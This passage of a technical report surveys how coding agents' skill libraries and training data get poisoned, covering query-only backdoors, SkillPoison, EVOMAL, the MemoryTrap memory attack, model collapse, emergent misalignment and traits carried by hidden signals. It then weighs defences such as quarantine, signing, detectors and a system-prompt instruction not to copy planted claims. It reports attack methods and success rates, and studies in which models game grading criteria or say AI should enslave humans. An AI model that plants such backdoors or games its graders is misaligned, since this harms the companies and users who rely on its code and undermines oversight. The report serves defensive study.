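Attackers may not need to supply the records. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) and *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* both study attackers who can only submit tasks. The agent carries out the tasks, learns from its own work and writes a backdoor into its skills. A backdoor is a hidden rule that takes effect only when a particular signal appears.

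This is difficult to do reliably. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, a simple version of the attack succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time on average and failed completely in three of eight settings. Sometimes the agent never wrote the rule down, and sometimes it wrote the rule into a skill that it didn't load later. In one run, changing the tasks raised the share of test tasks for which the agent had written down the rule from 40 to 80 per cent, but the agent never loaded the skill that contained it. Much the same thing happened with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's poisoned tools in the EVOMAL experiment. The improved attack, BadEvolve, did substantially better by identifying which step failed and adjusting the tasks to fix it.

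### SkillPoison

*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses only records of tasks that the agent completed correctly, whereas the attacks described so far need at least one entry, record or task with something wrong in it. The attacker picks records in which a certain behaviour was the right choice and adds notes that credit the success to that behaviour. The agent then writes a skill that recommends the behaviour in general, without the conditions that made it right, and later applies it where it is wrong. The download function behind the fixed menu became dangerous in the same way, but by accident.

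Checking each record for errors doesn't stop this attack, because the records contain none. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on two systems that turn experience into skills, using 15 records each time. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Task | AutoSkill | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 73.7% | 71.1% |
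| Whether two sentences mean the same | 17.9% | 95.7% |
| Writing data-analysis code | 30.6% | 36.6% |

On the code tasks, which are closer to a learning loop for software, the attack succeeded about a third of the time. The 95.7 per cent result that Zhang and colleagues emphasise comes from comparing sentences. With Trace2Skill, the share of correct programs fell from 53.6 to 36.0 per cent. The attack caused wrong answers rather than stolen data or security holes, so ordinary tests might catch much of the harm.

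With five records instead of 15, success at comparing sentences on Trace2Skill fell from 95.7 to 23.5 per cent. The attacker also has to be able to choose the records and attach notes to them, which takes more access than someone who only submits tasks would have.

Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks of this type are unreliable. In a preliminary test, they made 36 attempts with the methods of Ying and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues. The systems rejected 24 attempts, kept part of the unwanted behaviour in nine and kept all of it in three. But in their main experiment, Chen and colleagues' method succeeded 93.6 per cent of the time on a sentence-comparison task with Trace2Skill, almost as often as SkillPoison. Success rates for these attacks seem to depend so much on the task and test details that ranking the methods means little.

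These experiments show that a poisoned skill can outlast whatever caused it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 40 test attacks also persisted in Hermes, an open-source agent that updates itself. But a skill that stays in a library for years without producing another has a reproduction number of zero. Of the attacks on code described here, only EVOMAL was tested to see whether poisoned entries produce new ones after the originals are gone.

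### Outside experiments

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to describe poisoned code sustaining itself through an agent's own library outside an experiment. The invented package react-codeshift spread by accident, and people forking repositories did much of the copying.

*Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on the closest criminal case to self-poisoning, a malicious agent that looked for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents to mine cryptocurrency. That agent spread by breaking into new systems, whereas self-poisoning spreads through code that an agent retrieves and rewrites in its ordinary work.

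The term "AI worm" usually refers to programs that move between machines. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) describes an Anthropic report on a program that could split itself across 15 Android TV boxes. Anthropic considers such worms "months away". Unlike a worm, a poisoned entry can spread without getting into a new device, as long as the next request resembles its description.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. The marketplace audits examined published skills, but the copies in a self-poisoned library would be stored inside a company, under names that no attacker chose. If the copied flaw were a missing path check, the company would probably assume it was an ordinary mistake.

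## What happens when the corpus trains the next model

So far in this report, the corpus has influenced new code only through the generator's prompt. A company that has stored thousands of functions can also fine-tune the generator on them. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to make it more likely to write similar code.

If the invented company fine-tunes a model on a corpus full of download functions that lack a path check, the model may leave out the check even in a function that saves profile pictures, because it uses the same weights for everything it writes. Retrieval might never have picked a download function for that task. With retrieval, an engineer who finds the flaw can also look up which entries were in the prompt. After training there is no such list, and to be sure of removing the download functions' influence, the company would have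 to retrain an earlier version of the model without them.

### How rare patterns disappear

A model learns from a limited sample, and a sample can miss whatever is rare. Suppose 1% of the functions a model writes handle some unusual case, such as a hostile file name. The company trains the next model on 100 of these functions, chosen at random, and the new model reproduces the proportions in its sample perfectly. If a pattern appears in a share $q$ of functions and the sample contains $M$ of them, the chance that the sample misses the pattern is

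$$(1-q)^M$$

If 1% of functions contain the pattern for handling an unusual case, a random sample of 100 functions has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of missing it. The next model then never handles that case, and neither does any later model trained on its output. If the pattern survives, it has a similar risk of being lost in the next round, and the chance that it has disappeared after five rounds is nearly three in four. With 1,000 functions per round, the 1% pattern would almost certainly survive the first round, but a pattern found in one function per 1,000 would again have a 37% chance of disappearing.

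Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. The model first loses rare patterns, and later its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. A retrieved corpus can also lose variety through copying, but its original entries remain in storage.

To test the idea, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a very small language model, on Wikipedia articles. They used the model to generate an equally large set of text, trained the next generation on that text, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. The model trained on the real articles scored 34, and later generations that saw none of the original text scored 20 to 28 points higher. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original text,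 the decline was minor.

### Keeping the original data

Discarding all the old data every round is an extreme case. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares it with adding generated data to the old data. In linear models, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, the error keeps growing if new data replace the old but stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulate. Suppose one of the first 100 functions in the example above handles hostile file names and the company never discards it. After five more batches of 100, the next model's training data still contain at least one such function among the 600.

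*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by contrast, finds that mixing real and generated data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. *Strong Model Collapse* keeps the total amount of data fixed, so generated examples replace real ones, and compares the result with training on real data alone. A model's error can stay within a limit and still be higher than it would have been with only real data. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) is about this dispute.

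Newly collected real data can also help prevent collapse, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives how much weight each round of training must give it. A company whose developers accept mostly generated code will have less and less of this data.

The other common reply is that if a filter removes programs that don't work, the next model learns from better code than the last one wrote on average. In *LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance*, Rajbahadur, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture that included 3,412 solutions written by another model. They kept only solutions that were valid Python and did not test whether they were correct. The model's score on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming-contest problems, rose from 42.6 to 48.8 per cent. Generated code is evidently not harmful in itself, but this experiment did not test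 a loop, because it ran for a single round and used code from a separate model.

### Cleaner training code

The effect of ordinary flaws is easier to measure. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, fine-tuned a small DeepSeek-Coder model on about 4.4 million Python functions from open-source projects. A static scanner found problems in 4.98 per cent of these functions, ranging from unclosed files to security vulnerabilities. The researchers removed the flagged functions, along with some that weren't valid Python, and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the rest. Each copy then wrote its own version of the same 551,641 functions.

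The scanner flagged 5.85 per cent of the first copy's functions and 2.16 per cent of the second's. On a separate test of correctness, the two copies solved 51 and 50 per cent of the problems, so cleaning the data barely affected correctness. The published breakdown implies that security problems fell by about 45 per cent, from roughly 5,000 to 2,800, while the total number of flagged problems fell by 69 per cent. Some of the remaining flaws probably came from the model's original training data, which the researchers couldn't clean. They also used the same scanner to clean the data and to grade the output, so its counts omit any flaws it has no rule for.

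*Bridging Generation and Training* finds the same link in some of the 114 papers it reviews. Fourteen connect defective training code with incorrect output, and ten connect vulnerable training code with insecure output. But few studies change one property of the data and hold everything else constant. In one that did, removing examples that failed to compile led to more correct code. In another experiment, a hand-checked set of security fixes worked better than an unchecked set about 19 times as large.

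### Five rounds on a model's own code

Those results come from one round of training. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) reports five rounds with four small code models. In each round, the current model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selection. One fixed filter required code to compile, and another rejected short or repetitive code. Two more filters used the model's own scores. The table shows the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python tasks.

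| Model | Before | No filter | Best fixed filter | Best self-scoring filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model ended far below its starting score, whatever the filter. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs checks from outside the model, and they give a mathematical reason. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the chance that the generator writes program $y$ for task $x$, and $a(y,x)$ the chance that the filter accepts it. The next model then trains on programs with the distribution

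$$\frac{p(y\mid x)\,a(y,x)}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)\,a(y',x)}$$

If a model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write, $a$ is constant and cancels out, leaving $p(y\mid x)$, the same as with no filter.

The scores support this conclusion less clearly. Self-scoring gave the best final result on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. It did worse on MBPP+, another set of basic Python problems, where StarCoder2-3B solved 6.6 per cent with self-scoring and 17.2 per cent without a filter.

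The fixed filters were also weak, because none of them tested whether a program worked as intended. In a sample of 500 programs from the first round with the compile filter, 12 per cent ran without an error. Another 76 per cent stopped because a library was missing, and the researchers counted these as passes too. In one test, when they replaced 5 per cent of the training examples with fresh, verified code, the model kept 18 per cent of its original score, compared with 25 per cent without the fresh code.

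With no filter, about four-fifths of SantaCoder's total decline on HumanEval+ happened in the first round. A gradual loss of rare patterns would have spread the decline over more rounds, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused much of it. Fine-tuning another copy for just as long on human-written code would show how much of the decline comes from fine-tuning alone.

None of this research measures whether code becomes less secure over several generations of training. It also doesn't test large current models trained on a mix of human-written code and generated code that has passed proper tests, which is closer to what a careful company would do.

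### Insecure code and wider misbehaviour

Training on bad code can also change how a model behaves outside programming. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with vulnerable code and no warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar requests. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of these answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans.

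Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause the misalignment, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for vulnerabilities, for instance to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

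Every example in the main experiment was insecure. Betley and colleagues cite later research in which at least 75 per cent of the examples had to be insecure to produce the effect. In the collection that Improta and colleagues scanned, only about 1 per cent of functions had a security problem, so ordinary accepted code seems unlikely to cause it. A heavily poisoned library, like the one Qwen3-Coder-Next built up in the EVOMAL experiment, could come closer to that threshold, but the experiment did not include training a model on the library.

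### Traits that pass through harmless-looking code

Even if every flawed function is removed, the remaining code may pass on traits of the model that wrote it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to prefer a certain animal, such as owls, and had it write short Python programs. They removed any program that mentioned or hinted at the animal, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's far more often than before. When the teacher wrote lists of numbers instead, training on them raised the share of the student's answers that named owls from 12 per cent to more than 60 per cent.

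Misalignment passed from teacher to student in a similar way. The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that training on insecure code had made misaligned. Students trained on its number lists gave misaligned answers about 10 per cent of the time, roughly ten times the rate for students of well-behaved teachers. For students trained on its correct solutions to school mathematics problems, the rate was about 8 per cent. The code experiment tested only preferences for animals and trees, so it doesn't show that a tendency to write vulnerable code would pass to a student through functions that look secure.

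Traits passed reliably only between models with the same or closely matched starting weights. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose a teacher and a student start as identical networks, and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's output, even on unrelated data, its weights move partly in the direction the teacher's weights moved, or at worst at right angles to it.

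A company that fine-tunes a model on code written by a copy of the same model would meet this condition. Retrieval doesn't appear to carry the same risk. When the researchers put the data in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training on it, the model's preferences didn't shift towards the teacher's.

### When clean data strengthens poison

Earlier results were mixed on whether adding clean examples weakens poisoned training data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor however much clean data surrounded them, and another in which taking a quarter of the data from an unaffected teacher model nearly stopped a trait from passing on. The paper's own experiments show that clean data can also make poison more effective.

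In the main experiment, the researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction. A new student trained on the combined lists answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so the amount of training doesn't explain the result.

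Every poisoned list combines the number task with the name Michael, so the student can't tell which of the two goes with German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that it links German to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show that the task doesn't go with German, which leaves the name. They describe this with a simple regression model. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, and constants chosen for illustration, the student shows this fraction of the trait when it sees the name:

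$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1500}{n_p}+\dfrac{1500}{50+s\,n_c}}$$

Here $s$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, but adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

The effect was smaller for misalignment. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria after being given an instruction only to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time when given that instruction, compared with 4.3 per cent before any training. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the rate was 15.7 per cent. The rate stayed at about 4.5 per cent under an ordinary instruction, so a test without the grading-script instruction would have missed the change.

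In a company's corpus, the trigger might be a project name or a comment that one tool adds to all its code, and similar functions from other projects might provide the contrast. Clarke and colleagues didn't test this. They used small models and purpose-built poison. But their results mean that a company can't assume a batch of code is harmless just because a model trained only on that batch behaves well. More generally, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

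## Checks before code is stored and before it is reused

A flaw spreads through a learning loop only if the system stores the flawed code and later shows it to the generator. A company can interrupt this process when code enters the corpus or just before the generator reads it. The acceptance checks described earlier run when code is stored, and most of them test only whether the code is good enough for the current task. Code that the generator may copy for years should meet a higher standard.

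### Quarantine

The simplest way to apply a higher standard is to divide the corpus. Newly accepted code goes into quarantine, which retrieval can't search, and only entries that pass a second set of checks move into a searchable index. Let $Q_t$ be the quarantine, $I_t$ the index and $P_t$ the entries that reviewers promote at step $t$. When the new code $y_t$ passes the acceptance check, the update rule becomes

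$$y_t=G\big(x_t,R_k(x_t,I_t)\big),\qquad Q_{t+1}=(Q_t\setminus P_t)\cup\{y_t\},\qquad I_{t+1}=I_t\cup P_t$$

The generator now retrieves only from $I_t$, so the invented company can put its new invoice function on the website straight away and still keep it out of later prompts. If the function has the path traversal hole, the invoice page has it too, but the generator doesn't copy it into the next download page.

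While the code is in quarantine, the company tests and scans it again, this time as a model for other code. The tests of the download function should now include a hostile file name, sent by a program that doesn't normalize the address first. Path traversal is a familiar flaw, so together, these tests and a scanner would probably catch it. Tests and scanners are less help with rules that exist only in company policy, so a person should review the entry as well.

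The reviewer can also record the conditions that make the code safe. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for AI agents, would require each new skill to declare its inputs, outputs and network access before anyone approves it. The reviewer could likewise attach a note to the fixed-menu version of the download function, saying that file names must come from that menu.

NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes such a process for skills that the company publishes. A scanner first checks for security problems, personal data and licensing faults, and can reject a skill outright. The next stage compares the skill with those already in the catalogue. Agents then attempt a set of tasks with and without the skill, and the difference in their scores measures how much the skill helps. The skill's author describes what it does, who owns it and what risks it carries, and NVIDIA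 signs the finished folder after review.

The comparison with the catalogue might be the most valuable stage for the company's two download functions, because it would show the reviewer that the invoice function nearly duplicates the reports function. The company could then keep one function with an adjustable folder and have every download page call it, so a later repair would fix them all. The test with and without the skill would be less useful here, because an agent that can copy the flawed function will probably finish download pages faster, so the function would score well despite its flaw.

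*Agent Skill Security* (2026) instead applies fixed rules first, then has a language model audit whether a skill's description, permissions and instructions agree. The download function would probably pass that audit because it reads files, as described. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) mentions SemiA, a system that translates a skill into formal logic and tries to prove that it obeys set rules. A rule that the function never opens a file outside its folder would address the flaw directly, but someone would have to think of including it.

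Reviewing entries one at a time can also hide conflicts between them. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a service called Zep that groups related changes for the reviewer to accept or reject together. If someone submits a download function with the path check, grouping it with the older versions would make the reviewer less likely to overlook those versions when approving the new one.

### What a signature proves

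After the review, the curator (the person or team in charge of the index) signs the entry. Signing software uses a secret key to compute a signature from the folder's exact contents, and anyone with the matching public certificate can verify it. If someone changes a single character, verification fails. In the format that NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes, strict verification also fails if someone adds a file.

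A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the key signed this version and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code is correct. NVIDIA writes that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." If the reviewer overlooked the missing path check, every developer receives the same vulnerable function with a valid signature.

Code can carry a valid signature even if no person approved it. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. Strobes' *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026) reports that the packages carried valid signed certificates, although the attacker hadn't stolen any passwords for the package registry. According to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, the attacker had used the project's own release process, so security tools that checked the packages'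 origin found nothing wrong. A company that automatically signs code once it passes its tests has the same weakness, because anyone who can start that process can get code signed.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) recommends treating a signed skill as untrusted code until someone has verified that it behaves as described. Until then, a person would have to approve every irreversible action it takes. This limits the harm a bad skill can do when an agent runs it, but it doesn't stop a generator from copying the skill's flaws into new code. If the skill lacks a path check, for example, a generator that reads it may omit the same check from a new function on a public website.

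One property that makes signatures well suited to learning loops is that they don't carry over to imitations. If the generator models an invoice function on a signed reports function, the new function has different contents and no signature, so it starts in quarantine like any other new code.

### Testing detectors against EVOMAL

Wu and colleagues tested several defences against EVOMAL, the attack in which agents copied password-stealing code from eight planted entries into their own tools. They ran four existing detectors on the planted entries and the 275 poisoned tools that the six models wrote. To count false alarms, they also ran the detectors on the 232 ordinary library entries and the agents' clean tools.

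| Detector | Planted entries caught | Ordinary entries flagged | Agents' poisoned tools caught | Agents' clean tools flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned names | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Code scanner | 100% | 8% | 85% | 19% |
| Code scanner, after a small change to the attack | 25% | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Safety classifier | 25% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Detector of hidden instructions | 100% | 47% | 11% | 43% |

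The name list missed the agents' tools because the agents had renamed them. It also missed the planted entries, which is puzzling because their names were supposed to be on the list. The code scanner appears effective until the attacker changes one detail of how the code sends data. The detector of hidden instructions caught all eight planted entries but also flagged about 109 of the 232 ordinary ones, so discarding everything it flagged would remove nearly half the library.

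Wu and colleagues also tried a filter written for this attack, which inspected each new tool just before the agent stored it. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the filter kept every recognisable copy out of the library. But in 49 of 153 tasks the harmful code had already run, because the agent tried out its tool before storing it. The filter also rejected 17 per cent of harmless tools of a similar kind, and harmful code with simple disguises got past it.

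The timing problem applies to any check made when code is stored, however accurate. Generated code needs to run in isolation, without real passwords or network access, until it has passed the check. A company that isolates code only after a scanner flags it will often be too late.

### An instruction not to copy

The most effective defence that Wu and colleagues tested was a short instruction in the agent's system prompt, the standing text a company gives an agent before any task. The instruction warns that retrieved code may contain false claims about what new code must include, and tells the agent not to copy such material unless the task needs it.

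In the main attack, the instruction reduced self-poisoning from between 20.3 and 41.8 per cent of tasks to at most 1.8 per cent for all six models, including on a second, harder benchmark, and none of the harmful code ran. The highest rate in any test was 6.7 per cent, or one task out of 15. The instruction also worked over several rounds of the loop and in two other coding agents, OpenHands and Claude Code.

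The instruction kept working when the researchers disguised the attack, with self-poisoning at no more than 1.3 per cent. They didn't test an attacker who knows the exact wording and designs an entry to get round it. When they replaced the detailed instruction with a general warning to be careful, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still poisoned itself in about 30 per cent of tasks.

That result suggests the instruction works because it describes the features of this particular attack, which the same researchers designed. The instruction would probably do little about a missing path check.

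Wu and colleagues report no significant loss in task completion, but they counted a task as complete if the agent submitted an answer within 15 steps, regardless of the answer's quality. The agents also copied less from harmless helpers. In the control without an attack, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's copying fell from 13.7 to 2.0 per cent of tasks. Companies keep a corpus partly so that the generator will copy the good code in it, and an agent that copies less may leave out useful code, such as a path check.

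### Signed quarantine

Wu and colleagues also propose a quarantine with signatures, and they prove mathematically that it stops poisoned tools from spreading. Everything the agent writes goes into quarantine, and the system retrieves an entry only if the curator has signed it and listed it in a log that the agent can't edit. Since the agent can't realistically forge a signature, the chance that it ever retrieves one of its own poisoned tools is close to zero, whichever model it runs on.

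The instruction lowers the copy rate $c$ in the reproduction number $cq\phi$, while the quarantine reduces $q$, the number of tasks for which the system retrieves a poisoned copy, to almost zero. Even a high copy rate then has little effect, because the generator receives almost no poisoned copies.

The proof doesn't cover the first poisoned entry. If the curator has already signed one, the agent can keep copying it, and each copy can run its harmful code when the agent tests it. But the copies can't become examples for later copies, so removing the original would end the problem. In the experiment without a quarantine, removing the original didn't end it.

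The proof also assumes that the agent has no other way to read quarantined code, which is hard to arrange in practice. Once the invoice function is part of the company's website, a coding agent that searches the project can find it there, whatever its status in the corpus. Error messages and summaries of earlier work can also reveal quarantined code. A company would have to either restrict its agents to approved examples, which makes it harder for them to work on an existing project, or treat every merge as a decision to make the code available for copying.

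The guarantee is strongest if nothing ever leaves quarantine, but then the agent can't learn from its own work. Once reviewers start promoting entries, the guarantee depends on their judgement. If they approve a share $\alpha$ of the poisoned copies, the reproduction number becomes roughly

$$\rho=\alpha\,c\,q\,\phi$$

The poison dies out if this number is below 1. In the earlier example, with a reproduction number of 1.5, reviewers would have to stop just over a third of the copies. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, whose predicted number was 7.3, they would have to stop about 86 per cent. That prediction proved unreliable, so 86 per cent is only a rough guide.

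A reviewer who doesn't know about path traversal will approve the invoice function for the same reason they approved the reports function. For that flaw, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the quarantine only slows its spread.

### Copilot's check before use

A check made when stored code is read can take account of the current task, which was unknown when the code was stored. GitHub's Copilot uses this kind of check for the facts it stores about a project, each of which cites supporting code. At the start of a session, the system adds the project's most recent facts to the prompt, with an instruction to look up the cited lines before relying on them.

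If the code contradicts a memory, or the cited lines no longer exist, the agent is supposed to store a corrected version. GitHub considered having a separate service clean up all stored memories in the background, but decided that this would be complicated and expensive and would still leave some checking to do when a memory is used. Looking up a few lines of code added no significant delay in GitHub's tests.

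GitHub tested the system by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. GitHub reports that agents found the contradictions and corrected the memories in every case, but it doesn't say how many cases there were. These were the easiest kind of false memory to catch. An attacker who could add a real but unsafe function to the project could plant a memory that accurately described that function.

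GitHub also reports that developers merged 90 per cent of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83 per cent when it didn't. For Copilot's code reviews, 77 per cent of comments received positive feedback with memory, compared with 75 per cent without it. GitHub describes both differences as highly statistically significant.

This is good evidence that memory makes Copilot more useful, but GitHub didn't compare checked memories with unchecked ones, so it doesn't show that the citation check is responsible. It also doesn't show that the merged code was safer, because developers may be more willing to merge a change that follows the project's conventions, including its bad ones.

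As with the stored fact about the download helper, a citation can confirm that a convention exists but not that it is safe. The agent would have to check separately whether the cited code can handle customer-supplied names.

GitHub's current rules delete a stored fact after 28 days without use, but the 28 days may start again whenever Copilot validates the fact and uses it. An accurate memory of a popular but unsafe convention could therefore last as long as people keep asking Copilot for download pages.

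GitHub limits who can influence Copilot's memory. Copilot creates facts about a project only in response to people who can already change its code, and uses those facts only in the same project. This would keep out a stranger who publishes a poisoned example elsewhere, but not a malicious employee or someone using a stolen account. It also does nothing about honest mistakes.

### Microsoft's checks on what assistants remember

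GitHub's parent company, Microsoft, puts more emphasis on the moment when a memory is saved in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. Microsoft describes a hypothetical attack in which the assistant reads a shared document containing hidden instructions and does nothing unusual at first. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant changes its memory to suit the attacker.

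To prevent this, a classifier searches new memories for hidden instructions and removes them before the assistant stores anything. When the assistant explicitly saves a memory, another check compares the action with what the user asked for. Microsoft also logs memory updates so security staff can investigate them.

Microsoft doesn't give error rates for these checks. Wu and colleagues tested a small Meta detector of hidden instructions, so its poor results may not apply to Microsoft's. Even a perfect detector of this type would let the download function through, because the function contains no instructions. The check against the user's request wouldn't help much either, because the developer did ask for a download function.

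Two of Microsoft's general principles are more relevant to code. One is to treat retrieval as a risk decision by checking stored material again for relevance, age and tampering before using it. The other is to enforce limits outside the model, because "Prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary." Copilot's citation check and Wu and colleagues' instruction both rely on a model following its prompt, whereas ordinary software can enforce a signature check by refusing to retrieve unsigned entries.

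### Scan, then judge

Shao and colleagues propose two checks for tools that agents write themselves. A static scanner would inspect each new tool before the agent stores it, and before each use on a new task, a language model would judge whether the tool is safe. They say they did not test these checks.

The proposal fits the observed failures. A scanner might have caught the vulnerable stored tools, but only a check at the time of use could catch an agent using a sound tool unsafely.

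The scanner would look for the missing path check when the download function was added to the corpus. If it didn't flag the function because file names could only come from a fixed menu, the judge would review the function when a developer wanted to adapt it for the public website. The judge would need information about where the function came from and what the new page lets customers do.

A related experiment gives some idea of how well a model might judge code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. An agent running on Qwen3-235B refused 69.0 per cent of the samples when the prompt told it to assess the project's safety first, and 7.3 per cent without that instruction. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the instruction raised the refusal rate from 2.7 to 68.5 per cent.

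That is a large gain for one added instruction, but the agents still accepted nearly a third of the malicious samples. Every sample was malicious, so the refusal rates don't measure how often the agents would refuse safe projects. Newer models would probably catch more malicious samples and refuse fewer safe projects.

### What the checks cost

Reviewing a scanner's warnings can take far longer than running the scan. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran NVIDIA's scanner on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files used or considered by the company Workloft. The scanner took about 3.5 seconds per skill and produced 276 serious warnings, not counting thousands more from a single rule. They read all 276 and found nothing malicious. Seven were accurate and 269 were false alarms. At five minutes each, reading them would take 23 hours. The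 scanner did block nine of ten malicious skills that they planted as a test, so switching it off would also be risky.

Full review takes longer. Suppose the invented company accepts 100 new functions a week and one reviewer spends half an hour on each. In a 40-hour week the reviewer can check 80, so the queue grows by 20 a week. After ten weeks it contains 200 functions, and a new one waits two and a half weeks before the generator can use it as an example. The reviewer will be tempted to read faster as the queue grows.

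This delay slows the loop's learning, whether what it learns is good or bad. It matters most for procedures that agents rarely need. *Learning by Doing* points out that the first successful run may be the only evidence for a long time, and that agents must do without the procedure while the system waits for more. Zep therefore allows provisional skills based on evidence from one task, but gives them less weight in searches until they have a record of success. For code, this would make a new entry less likely to reach the prompt but would not exclude it.

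Judging entries by how they perform in use takes even less work, but Li notes in the survey of skill libraries that a harmful entry can reach users before there is enough evidence against it. An ordinary usage record might never show evidence against the download function, because every customer gets the right file and the function's success rate stays at 100 per cent until someone attacks it.

Strict checks also keep out good entries. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, calculated how much testing it takes to admit useful skills to a public collection while rarely admitting useless ones. They reanalysed results for 87 skills from SkillsBench, each tested on 18 pairs of runs with and without the skill. In a one-off statistical analysis, they found 21 that helped. A stricter method, designed for judging skills one by one as they arrive, admitted an average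 of only 2.4. Eighteen comparisons per skill were too few to show that the others helped, so some of the rejected skills may be useful.

They estimate that a typical helpful skill would need 56 comparisons to pass by itself, or 135 if the collection also limits the overall share of useless skills it admits. This needn't be expensive, since each of their live studies with Claude Haiku 5.5 and one other model cost less than $10. But someone has to supply enough different tasks and a reliable way to score the answers, and many companies don't have 135 realistic tests for a download function.

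Much of the need for strictness comes from repeated attempts. If a check wrongly passes a bad entry with probability $\alpha$ and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^n$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, this probability is 5% for one attempt and 40% for ten. A loop that sends failed code back for revision lets agents make many attempts. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, a useless skill submitted 20 times passed an otherwise sound test 42.4% of the time. Making the test stricter with each resubmission cut this to 2.4%. The company could do something similar by keeping a function's earlier failures with it in quarantine, so that the reviewer can see how many attempts it took.

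These tests measure whether a skill helps an agent, not whether its code is secure, so the company would need security tests as well. It doesn't have to put the same effort into every entry. If developers ask for download pages every month, the company can easily justify spending half a day on one secure download function. A script that converts a single old spreadsheet can stay in quarantine permanently.

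## Tracing and removing bad entries, and who is responsible

Suppose a security tester finds the path traversal hole in the invented company's reports page. An engineer repairs the page and deletes the download function from the corpus. But the invoice function, which has its own copy of the flaw, is still on the website and in the corpus. In the EVOMAL experiment, poison persisted in three of six models after the researchers removed every planted entry.

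Bad material can also spread outside the corpus. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a draft list of risks from a security nonprofit, describes malicious skills that write instructions into an agent's identity file. Those instructions remain after the user uninstalls the skill. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes a real example in Claude Code that Cisco researchers called MemoryTrap. If a developer opened a malicious project and approved the packages it needed, the attacker's instructions could reach the agent's memory and global settings, and then affect other projects. Anthropic closed this route by removing user memories from the system prompt. Cleaning up after such an attack means checking memory and settings as well as stored code.

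### A family tree of download functions

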